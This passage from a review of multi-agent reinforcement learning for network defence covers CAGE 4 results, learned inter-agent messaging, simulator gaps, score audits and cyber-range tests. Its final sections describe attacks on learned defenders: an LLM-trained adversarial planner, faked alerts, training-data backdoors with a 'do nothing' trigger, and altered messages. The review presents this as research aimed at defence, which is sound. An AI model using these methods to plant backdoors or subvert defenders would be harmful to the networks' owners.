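| Contest winner | Hand-written rules | −113.81 | – |
| Second place | Hand-written rules | −118.46 | – |
| H-MARL Expert | Hand-written master, learned sub-policies | −129.53 | 44.60 |
| ACDZero | Learned, with search | −150.03 | 19.85 |
| IPPO | Learned | −179.80 | 92.98 |
| H-MARL Meta | Learned at both levels, in two phases | −181.62 | 65.85 |
| KEEP | Learned, graph-based | −193.68 | 84 |
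| H-MARL Collective | Learned at both levels, all at once | −237.61 | 102.60 |
| Shared critic | Learned | −245.66 | 132.98 |

The spread is the standard deviation across episodes. The organisers did not label KEEP's figure of 84, but Rice and colleagues measured standard deviations between 49 and 83 when they ran KEEP themselves. The leaderboard gives only a mean for each entry. With a spread of 44.60 over 100 episodes, H-MARL Expert's mean is uncertain by about 4.5 points, so the winner's lead of 16 is probably real. Some smaller gaps, such as the 2 points between IPPO and H-MARL Meta, are too small to show which agent is better.

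None of the four heuristic teams released its code, but the winners described how their defender flagged a machine when an alert came in and kept the flag until it had used Remove or Restore there. The simulator reports an alert only on the step when it occurs, so a policy that uses only the latest observation has no record of the alert one step later, however long it trains. An agent that is busy with a Restore may therefore miss its chance to respond.

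Singh and colleagues measured the effect of such habits by adding one kind of information at a time to an IPPO team's observations. Remembering alerts improved the reward by 12%. Adding the malicious files found by the Analyse action improved it by a further 42%, and adding intruders' visits to decoys improved it by another 11%.

Memory helps, but good evidence helps more, partly because a defender that remembers every alert also remembers the false ones. Rice and colleagues kept a record of flagged machines while KEEP defended the network, with a scripted supervisor adding some Restores. At any given moment, only 28.5% of the flagged machines held an intruder, 1.37 times the rate among all the machines the agents guarded. A defender that restored every flagged machine would therefore waste most of its effort.

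People who write rules also know which tool to use. The official CAGE Challenge tutorial *Remove* explains that Remove works against an intruder with an ordinary user's access but not against one with root access, and it recommends using Analyse to get better evidence before acting. A rule can encode this in a line or two, but a learning agent has to discover that Analyse, which earns no reward by itself, is worthwhile when followed by a Restore of the right machine.

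The price of acting on poor evidence shows up in the scores. When Rice and colleagues ran KEEP and H-MARL Expert on the same episodes, H-MARL Expert was 51 points ahead, and about 40 of those came from the one-point penalty for each Restore. KEEP was simply ordering many more of them. HC-MARL, another hierarchical defender from 2026, points the same way. It forbids certain actions depending on the indicators of compromise, and by its developers' own test this restriction was worth 242 points, which accounts for its entire lead. (HC-MARL uses seven agents where CAGE 4 has five, so its total score does not belong in the table.)

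The heuristics, then, mostly encoded knowledge of what to observe and when to act on it, and developers can give a learner much of that knowledge. H-MARL Expert came close to the winners with a one-line rule and a better set of observations. None of this depended on messages between agents.

### Learning to send messages

In the CAGE 4 contest, each agent can do well by defending its own zone, because the standard attacker rarely moves from one zone into another. However, the Defence Science and Technology Group, the Australian agency that announced the contest, presented it as requiring agents to coordinate and communicate.

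Singh and colleagues built a version in which messages should matter more. Their attacker scanned other zones half the time, and the defenders devoted 90% of their actions to decoys. When an intruder touched a decoy, the agent in that zone broadcast the address of the machine the intruder came from, using three bits for the zone and four for the machine. The agent responsible for that machine treated the message as an indicator of compromise. The messages helped only slightly, because intruders could still arrive by phishing or avoid detection, and false alerts remained.

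In the database example, a message is more useful when the agents' estimates differ. Fixed roles work well while both agents put the probability at 0.4. If B's estimate rises to 0.7 and A still goes first, the average penalty is 2 + 7 = 9, compared with 2 + 4 = 6 if B goes first. A cannot know this from its own alerts, but one bit from B, meaning "my copy looks worse than usual", would be enough to switch the roles.

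Agents can also learn such a code for themselves. The simplest way is to treat sending a message as one more action and let trial and error find out which messages pay. Progress is slow, because the sender gets no direct feedback on how its message affected the receiver. Differentiable Inter-Agent Learning (DIAL) supplies that feedback, as Contractor (2024), in *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, explains. During training, B's network outputs a message $m$ as a continuous number, which goes straight into A's network as an input. The two networks then behave like one larger network. If $L_A$ is the error in A's estimate of how good its action was, the algorithm can work out how B's weights $\theta_B$ contributed to it:

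$$\frac{\partial L_A}{\partial \theta_B} = \frac{\partial L_A}{\partial m} \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta_B}$$

The first factor is how A's error would change with a slightly different message, and the second is how B's weights would have to change to produce that message. Training uses these factors to adjust B, and it adjusts A as well. After training, the agents no longer need gradients and round each message to 0 or 1 before sending it.

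*Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Contractor, Li and Al Mallah, 2025) tested DIAL with one-bit messages in CybORG, on networks much smaller than CAGE 4's. One agent guarded each subnet. A scripted attacker broke into the user subnet and tried to reach a server in the operational subnet. The paper compared DIAL with QMIX, whose agents use the full network state during training but send no messages afterwards. Contractor's thesis also tested DIAL with the messages switched off. Scores are average penalties with their standard deviations.

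| Scenario | DIAL | DIAL, no messages | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, 95% of break-ins detected | −4.9 ± 1.4 | −5.3 ± 1.4 | −4.2 ± 1.1 |
| Small network, 50% detected | −8.2 ± 1.5 | −9.1 ± 1.7 | −7.3 ± 1.2 |
| As above, and a message unlocks Analyse | −6.4 ± 0.9 | −9.5 ± 1.5 | −7.1 ± 1.3 |
| As above, and agents can block traffic | −3.6 ± 0.8 | −16.9 ± 1.9 | −7.8 ± 1.2 |
| As above, with users who cause false alerts | −18.4 ± 1.8 | – | −32.7 ± 2.3 |
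| Large network, with blocking | −26.4 ± 1.5 | – | −43.4 ± 4.6 |

Messages made little difference in the first two scenarios. Early in training, the operational agent used them to warn the user agent about port scans (probes for services to attack), but the agents later stopped using them. Each agent could manage without messages by running Analyse every few steps.

The researchers then allowed DIAL agents to use Analyse only after an alert in their own subnet or a message from another agent. Under this rule, DIAL did better than QMIX, and by a large margin when blocking was available. Without messages, the option to block traffic made the team much worse, perhaps because each block carries a one-point penalty and an agent that cannot tell where an attack comes from will often block to no effect.

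The comparison without messages cannot show how much of the improvement came from communication alone. The DIAL agents learned when to send the bit, but the researchers had already decided that receiving it would unlock an investigation. The agents in the other two columns could use Analyse at any time, so the DIAL agents had a narrower and better-organised set of choices as well as a channel, and the comparison removes both.

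### A cheap code that people struggle to read

In the successful runs, the operational agent learned to send a 1 when it detected a port scan or a break-in attempt on its own machines. The user agent responded with the Analyse action, found the intruder that its own monitoring had missed, and restored the machine. When blocking was available, the operational agent also cut off traffic from the user subnet while it waited.

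This coordination takes very little bandwidth. An agent does not need to send anything when the bit is 0. Even if it sent a 1 on every step of a 30-step episode, it would send 30 bits in total, about as much as a four-letter word. Longer messages did not improve the results.

An analyst who finds a 1 in the logs will not know what it means. It could stand for a scan or a break-in, because the user agent responds to both in the same way. Training rewards a message only for its effect on the receiver, so nothing ties it to a description that a person would use. The researchers fixed one part of the code in advance by making only a 1 count as a message and unlock Analyse. Without that rule, the roles of 0 and 1 would also be arbitrary, and a second training run could reverse them. The agents also remember earlier steps, so the same bit could mean different things early and late in an episode.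 Contractor worked out what the bit meant by going through sample games move by move.

A one-bit message is still fairly easy to decode this way, but the eight bits allowed in CAGE 4 give 256 possible messages. Contractor lists readable messages among DIAL's advantages over methods such as CommNet, in which agents send each other the internal values of their neural networks. Singh and colleagues designed a seven-bit code by hand, and anyone who knows its layout can read the zone and the machine from a message. An analyst can then check that machine for an intruder, which can also reveal a false warning from a captured agent.

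## What simulator scores say about a learned defender

Every score in the last section, like nearly all the evidence on learned defenders, comes from a simulator. The few tests outside simulators have mostly used small networks of virtual machines.

Hicks and colleagues, drawing on a November 2025 workshop of 25 specialists, describe two gaps between a simulator and a real network. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network and a real one, including its users and attackers. The modelling gap comes from turning a network into a reinforcement learning problem, which requires developers to decide what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how long a step lasts and what earns a reward. Even a perfect copy of a company's network, which would close the virtualisation gap, would not narrow the modelling gap.

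Both gaps affect what a defender learns. In some simulators, the agent can see whether a machine is compromised, which the workshop participants called a "magic" observation because no monitoring tool can supply it reliably. CAGE 4 avoids this, but its simulated users raise false alerts at a fixed rate of 1%, and real users are harder to tell apart from attackers. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) gives the example of an administrator's routine health check, which produces a port scan that looks exactly like an intruder's. In most simulators, attackers and defenders also take turns, though on a real network they can act at any time. Simulations are also much smaller in scale. A CAGE 4 agent observes at most 210 numbers, while one workstation's disk can hold a terabyte of data.

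### Checking the CAGE 4 scores

Even within the simulator, a score may not measure what readers assume. To test this, Rice and colleagues reran KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two learned CAGE 4 defenders with public code and trained weights, for 100 episodes with each of four random seeds. KEEP averaged −191.34, against a published −193.68, and H-MARL Expert averaged −131.34, against −129.53. Both published scores are therefore reproducible, and the problems are in what goes into them.

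One problem is that the simulator can deduct points for orders it discards because an agent is busy. Suppose an agent begins a Restore at step 10, which keeps it busy until step 14, and it orders another Restore at each of steps 11 to 14. The simulator discards the four extra orders without an error message but still deducts a point for each, so the team loses five points for one rebuild. The observation described in the contest's documentation does not show whether an agent is busy, so a developer who relies on that observation has to track how long each action takes.

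KEEP and H-MARL avoid the problem because their code reads the busy signal from elsewhere in the simulator. When Rice and colleagues switched off H-MARL's check, it sent 146 Restores per episode to busy agents and its score fell from −136.43 to −282.41. But the actions that ran were identical at every step of all 100 episodes, so the same defence of the same network can earn either score. KEEP's score fell from −187.32 to −286.90, and the gap between the two defenders' scores shrank from 51 points to 4.5.

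The one-point penalty for each Restore affects the scores even when no agent wastes an order. KEEP ordered about 77 Restores per episode, and the penalty made up 41.4% of its total loss, compared with 27.3% for H-MARL. According to a comment in the simulator's code, the penalty is for the machine's downtime. That is reasonable to penalise, but a larger or smaller penalty would change the gap between the defenders. The penalty also casts doubt on a score from HC-MARL, the seven-agent defender mentioned earlier. Its developers report a loss of 146 points, but in separate trials it made about 230 Restores per episode, which alone would lose it about 230 points. Either the reported score leaves out the penalty or the scored runs used far fewer Restores.

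### How much of a score is chance

The contest's evaluation script fixes the random seed for the simulated network but not for KEEP's random choice of actions, so the same policy gets a different score each time it runs on the same networks.

To measure the effect, Rice and colleagues ran KEEP four times on the same 100 starting conditions. Scores from the same starting conditions had a standard deviation of 59.39 points. The differences between starting conditions had a standard deviation of only 21.03. The share of the variance that came from KEEP's own draws was therefore

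$$\frac{59.39^2}{59.39^2 + 21.03^2} \approx 88.9\%$$

This includes indirect effects, since when KEEP acts differently, it also changes what the attacker and the users do next. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 71.6% to 99.8%, and a few extreme episodes contribute a lot to it. Without the five most variable episodes, the share is 72%.

An average over 100 episodes still has a standard error of about 6.3 points. Two runs of the same KEEP policy differed by as much as 14.9 points. The contest's first and second places were only 4.65 points apart, so if those entries were as variable as KEEP, the leaderboard can't show which was better. The 51-point gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert is much larger than this noise.

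Making KEEP always choose its most probable action removes the randomness but worsens its average score from −187.32 to −552.22. Researchers who publish a score therefore need to state whether the policy sampled its actions or always chose the most probable one.

### When a supervisor's orders disappear

Rice and colleagues found the discarded orders while studying what a supervisor could add to a learned team. Their supervisor was a scripted rule with access to the true state of the network. When an intruder was on a machine, the rule ordered the responsible agent to restore it, with at least 32 steps between orders to the same agent. At first the rule sent orders immediately, even if the agent was busy.

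With the standard attacker, a supervisor that knew exactly which machines were compromised seemed to do harm, because it lowered H-MARL's score by 24.3 points. Its Restores did help the network, but the penalties for them, including those that never ran, outweighed the benefit. When the supervisor instead waited for each agent to become idle, H-MARL's score rose by 3.3 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. Changing only the timing raised the score by 27.6 points for H-MARL and 25.3 for KEEP.

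The researchers also wrote a harsher attacker that gains administrator access sooner and spends more time on Impact. It increased both defenders' losses about sixfold. Only 60.5% of the immediate orders to KEEP ran, and only 35.8% of those to H-MARL, compared with about 99% when the supervisor waited. Waiting was now worth 172.7 points for KEEP and 316.3 for H-MARL. It also undid three conclusions that Rice and colleagues had drawn from their early tests:

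| Early conclusion | Measure | Orders sent immediately | Orders held until idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-MARL is harder to supervise than KEEP | Share of the harsher attacker's extra damage recovered | 14.0% for H-MARL, 48.7% for KEEP | 58.7% for H-MARL, 67.3% for KEEP |
| Spaced-out orders work better than a burst | Points gained per order | 8.3 spaced, 3.1 in a burst | 13.3 spaced, 11.2 in a burst |
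| Decoys hurt a supervised defender | Points lost by a rule-based defender that adds decoys | 243.6 | 40.7 |

In the burst test, the supervisor sent 77 orders per episode, as fast as it found targets, but fewer than 15 ran. A study with human supervisors could easily repeat the mistake, because a person who clicks "restore" and sees no error will assume the rebuild has begun.

The measured accuracy of KEEP's Restores also depends on what counts as a correct target. It is 71.6% if any machine with an unresolved alert counts, but only 45.6% if the machine must hold an intruder. Rice and colleagues checked five published comparisons of CAGE 4 defenders or attackers. None gave all the details needed to compare its numbers with another's: the exact version of the defender, the random seeds and spread, the scoring rule and the attacker.

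The audit covers one simulator, two learned defenders and a scripted supervisor, so it does not show how a person would supervise the team. The discarded orders do not affect the earlier CAGE 2 contest, where every action finishes in a single step. The audit does not include the hand-written defenders that won CAGE 4, because their developers never released the code.

### The reward changes what the agent learns

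Even a correctly calculated score depends on what the simulator's designers chose to reward. Most simulators, including CAGE 4, use dense rewards, which assign values to many different events. This gives the agent frequent feedback but also fixes how much each event counts relative to the others, such as how many restored machines equal one failed login. Sparse rewards score only a few outcomes and leave the agent to work out the rest.

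In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) compared the two kinds of reward in Yawning Titan, an abstract simulator, and MiniCAGE, a faster version of the CAGE 2 network. They trained 25 agents for each setting and tested each agent for 1,000 episodes. They measured performance by counting compromised machines, because reward scores aren't comparable between agents trained on different rewards.

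Bates and colleagues also counted machines that are compromised only briefly. Suppose two machines are compromised, and an attacker takes over a third that the defender restores before the step ends. The simulator's reward reflects only two compromised machines, but they take the larger number, $\max(3, 2) = 3$. Lower scores in the table are better.

| Reward | Yawning Titan, average | MiniCAGE, average | MiniCAGE, worst 5% |
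|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse: a point while the network is clean | 2.69 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Sparse: the same, plus a penalty for the worst outcome | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Sparse: only the penalty for the worst outcome | 10.29 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Dense, with penalties for actions | 6.21 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

Rewarding a clean network worked best on average in both simulators. Penalising only the worst outcome did badly, probably because that outcome becomes rarer as the agent improves, leaving it less to learn from.

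In MiniCAGE, agents rewarded for a clean network also restored machines less often than those trained on the standard dense reward, even though restoring carried no penalty. They kept most intruders on ordinary users' machines, away from the important servers. But attackers disrupted the operational server, their final target, 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03 under the dense reward. The worst 5% of results were also worse, with 3.11 compromised machines compared with 2.02. Bates and colleagues recommend sparse rewards by default, but an owner who cares most about that server, or about the worst outcomes, might reasonably choose the dense reward.

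Turn order made an even larger difference than the reward. In a 50-machine Yawning Titan network where the attacker always moved first, all 25 agents rewarded for a clean network learned the best possible defence. It left an average of 0.9 machines compromised, because the attacker struck on 90% of steps and the defender could only repair the damage afterwards. When turn order varied and the attacker could sometimes move twice in a row, the average rose to 27 machines. With the best reward for that setting, it was still 18.

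These agents worked alone and started each episode on a clean or nearly clean network. A team would also have to work out which member had kept the network clean, and an agent installed on a network that already has an intruder might rarely earn the reward.

### What a better simulator would need

Many of the workshop's recommendations address these problems. Hicks and colleagues advise developers to define the real defence task and its success criteria before building anything, then start with the smallest version that preserves the essential decisions. They recommend building observations from logs and alerts that a real company would have, and using real network data to model ordinary users. They also recommend that attackers vary their strategies and, where possible, learn alongside the defenders.

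The paper advises developers to model how long each action takes, let actions overlap and avoid fixed turns. It also advises them to stop agents from choosing actions that can't run, as KEEP's and H-MARL's busy checks do. For testing, it recommends training several agents from different random seeds, counting attacked machines as well as rewards, and comparing a simple simulator with real software on virtual machines to check that actions have the same effects in both. It also favours sparse rewards, but this is hardly independent support, since Bates and Hicks co-wrote the paper.

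### From a simulator to 37 virtual machines

The largest test of this kind so far took place in a cyber range run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained defenders in a simulator and then moved them, without further training, to a network of 37 virtual machines. All the comparable tests they found had used fewer than ten.

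The machines ran Windows and Linux, and simulated users exchanged emails, opened files and logged in remotely. An automated attacker had two hours to break in. Every 30 seconds, a single defending agent received any new alerts and could shut down a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network. The defender lost points both for compromised machines and for machines it had disabled. The researchers ran 134 episodes and asked five people experienced in analysing logs to do the same job. The table shows the average scores with simulated users present. Scores closer to zero are better.

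| Defender | Attacker explores widely | Attacker heads for the payroll server |
|---|---|---|
| People | −2,875 | −2,956 |
| Learned, trained with false and missed alerts | −8,597 | −5,812 |
| Does nothing | −10,875 | −2,883 |
| Hand-written rule | −12,157 | −9,525 |
| Learned, trained with perfect alerts | −14,270 | −13,205 |

Against both attackers, the agent trained with perfect alerts did worse than doing nothing. Training with a 1% rate of false and missed alerts produced the best automated defender, although its results against the exploring attacker varied widely. The actual rate of false alerts was 3.3% when users were present. False alerts made the agents disable healthy machines and may also have given the attacker time while the agents responded.

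The hand-written rule was a weak baseline because it responded to every alert that the system matched to a step in an attack. Beating it is therefore little evidence of how the agents would compare with a carefully designed playbook. People did far better than any agent against the exploring attacker, mainly by ignoring false alerts. Against the attacker heading for the payroll server, they scored about the same as a defender that did nothing. That attacker took few valuable machines, so most defensive actions lost more points than they saved.

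Other problems would never have come up in a simulator. Some commands failed because the monitoring software's queues were full, but the agents treated them as successful. An early version of the blocking action also cut off a machine's own alerts, so the defender could no longer see what was happening there. Simulated users switched machines back on after the agent had shut them down. For a time the attack tool was broken, and the researchers credited the defenders with stopping it until they found that doing nothing worked just as well.

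### Learning on the network itself

Du and Kiekintveld avoided having to transfer a defender from a simulator by training it directly on eight virtual machines with real services and known vulnerabilities. They call this an operational network, but its users and attackers were scripted. Each episode lasted about eight minutes, and eight copies of the network ran in parallel for three days. That allows at most about 4,100 episodes, or 415,000 steps, compared with the 2.5 million steps that Bates and colleagues used to train each MiniCAGE agent.

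The defender learned from so few steps by building a model of how the network responds and doing most of its practice inside that model. It scored −48 against a cautious attacker that retreats when it suspects a decoy, compared with −138 for hand-written rules and −178 for doing nothing. Against a bolder attacker, the three scores were −38, −88 and −285. Training also used a record of what the attacker did at each step, which a company would not have for a real intrusion.

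Evidence is mixed on how well agents maintain their performance when moved to a different environment. Du and Kiekintveld cite an early CybORG test in which policies trained in the simulator succeeded only 66% of the time in the matching emulator. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, moved attacking agents between simulators. The agents lost no performance when the simulators were closely matched, but in another case the win rate fell from 60.5% to 45.2%.

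### Military demonstrations and production use

The UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) programme took learned defenders closer to military equipment. It developed environments ranging from an abstract simulator to virtual machines connected to physical hardware. Hicks and colleagues report that researchers had some success moving an agent from PrimAITE, one of the programme's simulators, to the most realistic environment, though it took a great deal of engineering. Another prototype was tested against a live attack on a physical network that included servers, laptops and a robot, and it blocked connections from the machines the attacker was using.

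Frazer-Nash (2025), the consultancy that led the programme's concept research, describes its outcome as a "world-first demonstration" of autonomous cyber defence in a representative military system. The company is describing its own work, and a demonstration can show that an agent can respond without showing how often it would respond wrongly. ARCD also paid for work on that question. QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* describes a six-phase process for collecting evidence on whether an agent is safe and fit for purpose. The company tried the process on agents trained by someone else.

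Rice and colleagues still know of no learned response policy in production. Nyberg and colleagues consider their own agents far from practical for a real organisation, mainly because of the false alerts. ARCD's successor has a more modest aim for now. Frazer-Nash's *New contract award to extend UK Defence Cyber research* (2025) announces two years of work on cyber situational awareness to support human users or future teams of people and AI.

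## How attackers can defeat or misuse learned defenders

Almost every attacker in these tests followed a script written before the defender existed. A real intruder can study the defender and look for attacks it handles badly. Palmer and colleagues list this as one of three open problems for reinforcement learning in network defence. The other two are the huge number of possible states and the huge number of possible actions.

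The damage an intruder can do depends on what they can reach. Anyone inside the network can change the alerts that the agents receive by behaving differently. Editing the training data, altering messages between agents or taking over an agent requires more access but gives more control. Researchers have tested attacks through behaviour and training data on simulated network defenders. Most of the evidence on altered messages and compromised agents comes from games and control tasks.

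### An attacker that trains against the defender

Training improves a policy only in the situations it covers. In CAGE 4, defenders practise against one fixed mix of scans, break-ins and Impacts. If an intruder attacks different machines or moves in a different order, the policy may respond badly.

Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, trained a language model to find such attacks. Their system has three parts. A summariser condenses the log of an earlier attack, a planner writes a strategy, and a coder turns the strategy into a program that controls the attacker for a whole episode. Only the planner learns. It has 7 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. In each round it writes eight strategies for the same log, and the system runs each one against the defender, whose policy stays fixed. Strategy $i$, with score $r_i$, then gets the advantage

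$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

and training makes strategies with a positive advantage more likely. The score comes from the attack log. It rises with each machine taken over and each Impact, and falls with each failed break-in.

The programs used only existing hacking techniques. In CAGE 4 they rewrote three parts of the standard attacker: how likely it is to take each action, which machines it prefers, and how it updates its records after each step. The system penalised programs that tried to read hidden information, such as which machines were decoys. The researchers trained a separate planner for each defender and ran 500 test episodes in each of three runs. They also trained an ordinary PPO attacker against each defender for comparison.

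| CAGE 4 defender | Standard attacker | PPO attacker | Trident | Extra loss under Trident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −202 | −311 | −2,084 | 930% |
| H-MARL, version "HMARL3" | −133 | −272 | −850 | 541% |
| H-MARL, version "HMARL4" | −941 | −315 | −2,242 | 138% |
| IPPO | −171 | −262 | −1,717 | 903% |

Trident's headline figure, an average loss of 628%, is the mean of the last column. Each percentage compares a defender's loss under Trident with its loss against the standard attacker, so on average the losses grew to about seven times their usual size. The figure doesn't count compromised machines, and it gives a lot of weight to defenders that started with small losses. HMARL4 lost 1,301 extra points, an increase of only 138%, while HMARL3 lost 717 extra points, an increase of 541%. Adding the four losses before comparing them gives an increase of 376%.

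Masukawa and colleagues attribute the damage to blind spots the defenders developed by training against one fixed script. In their published example, the standard attacker gives equal priority to machines at every stage of compromise. Trident's version gives three times as much priority to machines where it already has administrator access as to those it has only found or scanned. It therefore probably reaches Impact more often before a defender can rebuild the machine.

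A more aggressive attacker would hurt almost any defender, learned or not. Rice and colleagues wrote such an attacker by hand, and it raised the losses of KEEP and H-MARL Expert about sixfold. Trident raised HMARL3's losses by about the same factor and KEEP's by much more. The researchers did not test a hand-written defender, so the experiment cannot show how much of the damage came from weaknesses in the learned policies and how much from the strength of the attacker.

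These results show that a weak test can be misleading. The PPO attacker had more than three times as much practice in the simulator as Trident but did far less damage, and against HMARL4 it did less than the standard script. Without any training against the defender, the planner's language model raised losses by an average of 183%, so most of Trident's effect came from that training.

The fifth defender worked alone in CyberWheel, another simulator, on a network of 15 machines. Its reward fell from 4,575 to 36, a drop of over 99%. The attacker learned to abandon a machine after repeated failures, because the machine might be a decoy. Masukawa and colleagues call this an autonomous discovery, but their scoring subtracted 0.5 for touching a decoy, ten times what a successful scan earned, so the attacker had a strong hint. The defender also earns reward when an intruder falls for a decoy, so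 part of the drop reflects missed decoy rewards rather than extra damage. The PPO attacker did just as well, pushing the reward to −66, so it didn't take a language model to find this defender's weakness, its reliance on decoys.

Weak tests are common in this field. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers on reinforcement learning for security, excluding multi-agent systems, and found an average of 5.8 methodological pitfalls per paper. According to Masukawa and colleagues, using a fixed attacker is one of the most common pitfalls. Training against varied attackers is the obvious remedy, but it helps only if their attacks include something like the real one.

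### False alerts that make the defender cause an outage

An intruder can also aim at what the agent observes. Researchers usually study this by adding a small change $\delta$ to the agent's observation $o$:

$$\hat{o} = o + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, describes this as the usual form of the attack. It works because a neural network adds up many inputs, so tiny changes that all push in the same direction can change the chosen action.

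Direct tampering with a defender's observations suits camera images better than networks. Most entries in a CAGE 4 observation are yes-or-no, and an intruder usually cannot write to them directly. *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (2021) treats direct tampering as unrealistic for network defence and describes an indirect threat, in which the intruder acts on the network so that correctly working monitoring tools produce misleading observations.

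The database example shows how little this may take. Suppose an agent puts the probability of an intruder on its copy at 0.1, and then an alert arrives that is three times as likely on a compromised copy as on a clean one. The new estimate is

$$p = \frac{3 \times 0.1}{3 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.9} = 0.25$$

That is above the threshold of 0.2, so the agent restores the copy. If an attacker set off the alert on purpose and the copy was clean, the team loses 2 points and gains nothing. If the agents act independently, one such alert on each copy is enough to cause the 24-point outage.

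The agent's arithmetic was correct, but it wrongly treated alerts as if they were as reliable as in training, when nobody was faking them. Fake alerts are also hard to tell apart from ordinary false positives, which make up about 20% to 32% of alerts according to surveys cited in *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024).

The attacker can also repeat the trick. A Restore in CAGE 4 takes five steps, so 100 Restores in a row would keep a machine offline for an entire episode. If the owner raised the threshold from 0.2 to 0.3, the agent would ignore the false alert. But the slow intruder who used to keep the estimate at 0.15 could now let it rise to 0.3, where the average penalty is 3 points for waiting and 2 for a Restore. Coordination is a better defence. With both estimates at 0.25, the average penalty is 5 if both agents wait and 4.5 if exactly one restores, so a coordinated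 team would keep one copy online.

Drastic actions by a defender give an attacker more to exploit. In the Swedish cyber range, blocking a machine's traffic also stopped its alerts, so an attacker who could trigger the block would gain a machine the defender couldn't observe. Nyberg and colleagues also gave an early version of their defenders an action for deleting user accounts, which they describe under the heading "Load-bearing User Accounts".

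Rules that limit damage can become targets too. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attacked teams that had learned to earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. These were control tasks, not cyber defence. The attacker slightly changed the observations of a few agents to push them towards harmful actions. Since the other agents might compensate, as drivers brake when another car pulls out, the attack chooses actions that do the most harm even after the best response:

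$$a_M^* = \arg\max_{a_M}\ \min_{v_U}\ Q_c(s,\ a_M,\ a_U + v_U)$$

Here $Q_c$ estimates the future safety cost, $a_M$ denotes the actions of the agents under attack, $a_U$ denotes the normal actions of the other agents, and $v_U$ is the bounded adjustment those other agents make.

Safety costs rose more than under earlier attacks, but the teams earned about as much reward as before, so an owner who monitored only the reward would miss the attack. Zhu and colleagues argue that shared safety rules make agents easier to target, because each agent relies on the others to obey the rules and so behaves more predictably. They also derive an upper limit on the extra safety cost. That upper limit grows with the square of the number of agents under attack, but only in proportion to $\epsilon$. Attacking two agents instead of one could quadruple the limit, though the actual damage may be much lower.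 The attack assumes knowledge of the agents' algorithms and the full state of the system that few intruders would have.

### Backdoors planted in training

An attacker who can edit the records a policy is trained on can change the policy. They can also plant a backdoor, which makes the agent take a chosen action whenever a particular signal, the trigger, appears, but leaves its behaviour otherwise normal. The agent's owner can't find the backdoor by reading the policy, as they could with a playbook, because a learned policy has no written rules.

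In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) planted backdoors in the single defender of CAGE 2 and in agents for Atari games and simulated driving. The trigger in CAGE 2 was meant to make the defender do nothing.

Earlier attacks attached very large rewards to the target action, the one the attacker wants the agent to take. A developer can catch those attacks by checking for rewards outside the normal range. Rathbun and colleagues kept all rewards within that range and altered the recorded actions instead. After an episode, the attacker picks some steps where the agent did well, adds the trigger to the recorded observations, and replaces the recorded actions with the target action. Training then credits the target action with results that other actions produced.

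An example from the paper shows why this is so much stronger. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The right action leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, which is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma) = 99$ with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$. The attacker's action ends the episode with no reward. Changing its reward within the normal range can raise its value to at most 1. Once the records also credit the attacker's action with the right action's results, it is worth $1 + 99 = 100$, and the agent learns to prefer it when the trigger is present. The researchers prove that the best policy for all other situations stays the same, so ordinary testing has little chance of revealing the backdoor.

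The results for CAGE 2 were as follows. The two older attacks had to keep their rewards within the normal range as well.

| Attack | Triggered defender does nothing, 1% of steps edited | 0.5% edited |
|---|---|---|
| Rathbun and colleagues | 93.2% | 30.6% |
| TrojDRL | 5.6% | 0% |
| SleeperNets | 0.1% | 0% |

The figures for the new attack have standard deviations of about 15 percentage points. Without the swapped actions, its success rate stayed below 5%. CAGE 2 was harder to attack than the Atari games, where editing at most 0.3% of steps made the agent take the attacker's chosen action every time the trigger appeared. Rathbun and colleagues suspect that this is because a CAGE 2 defender has many actions to choose from and doing nothing is always a poor choice.

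The attacker needs to read and edit the training records, which a supplier or an intruder on the training server could do but an outsider normally can't. An agent that keeps learning after installation may be easier to attack, because intruders can add to its training data by acting on the network. Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* that an attacker could poison a learning network defender while seeing only part of the network and having no direct access to the model. This is a serious problem for adaptation, because the data an agent would use to adapt to a new attacker comes partly from that attacker.

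### Altered messages between agents

In *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026), Standen, Kim and Szabo altered messages in simple team games. In the largest game, up to 20 cars cross four junctions, and each car can only stop or go. The attack targets one car at a time and changes some of the messages it receives. When the cars shared their full observations, attacking about half the steps raised collisions per episode from 0.14 to about 18.

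Changing the victim's action did little harm by itself. One older method changed the action on every step it attacked, but collisions stayed at about 0.16. The damaging attacks tried to make the victim take the action that its own policy rated worst. They required full knowledge of that policy, and the researchers assumed the attacker had this knowledge so that they could study the worst case.

Teams that had learned a short code, in which each message was two numbers that were either 1 or −1, were much harder to attack. With about half the steps under attack, the most damaging method raised collisions only from 0.16 to 0.51. This result may not carry over to the eight-bit messages in CAGE 4. Standen and colleagues limited each change to a distance of 1, and two different messages in the code are at least 2 apart, so their attacker could distort a message but not replace it with another valid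 one. An intruder who controls a network link may be able to flip a bit.

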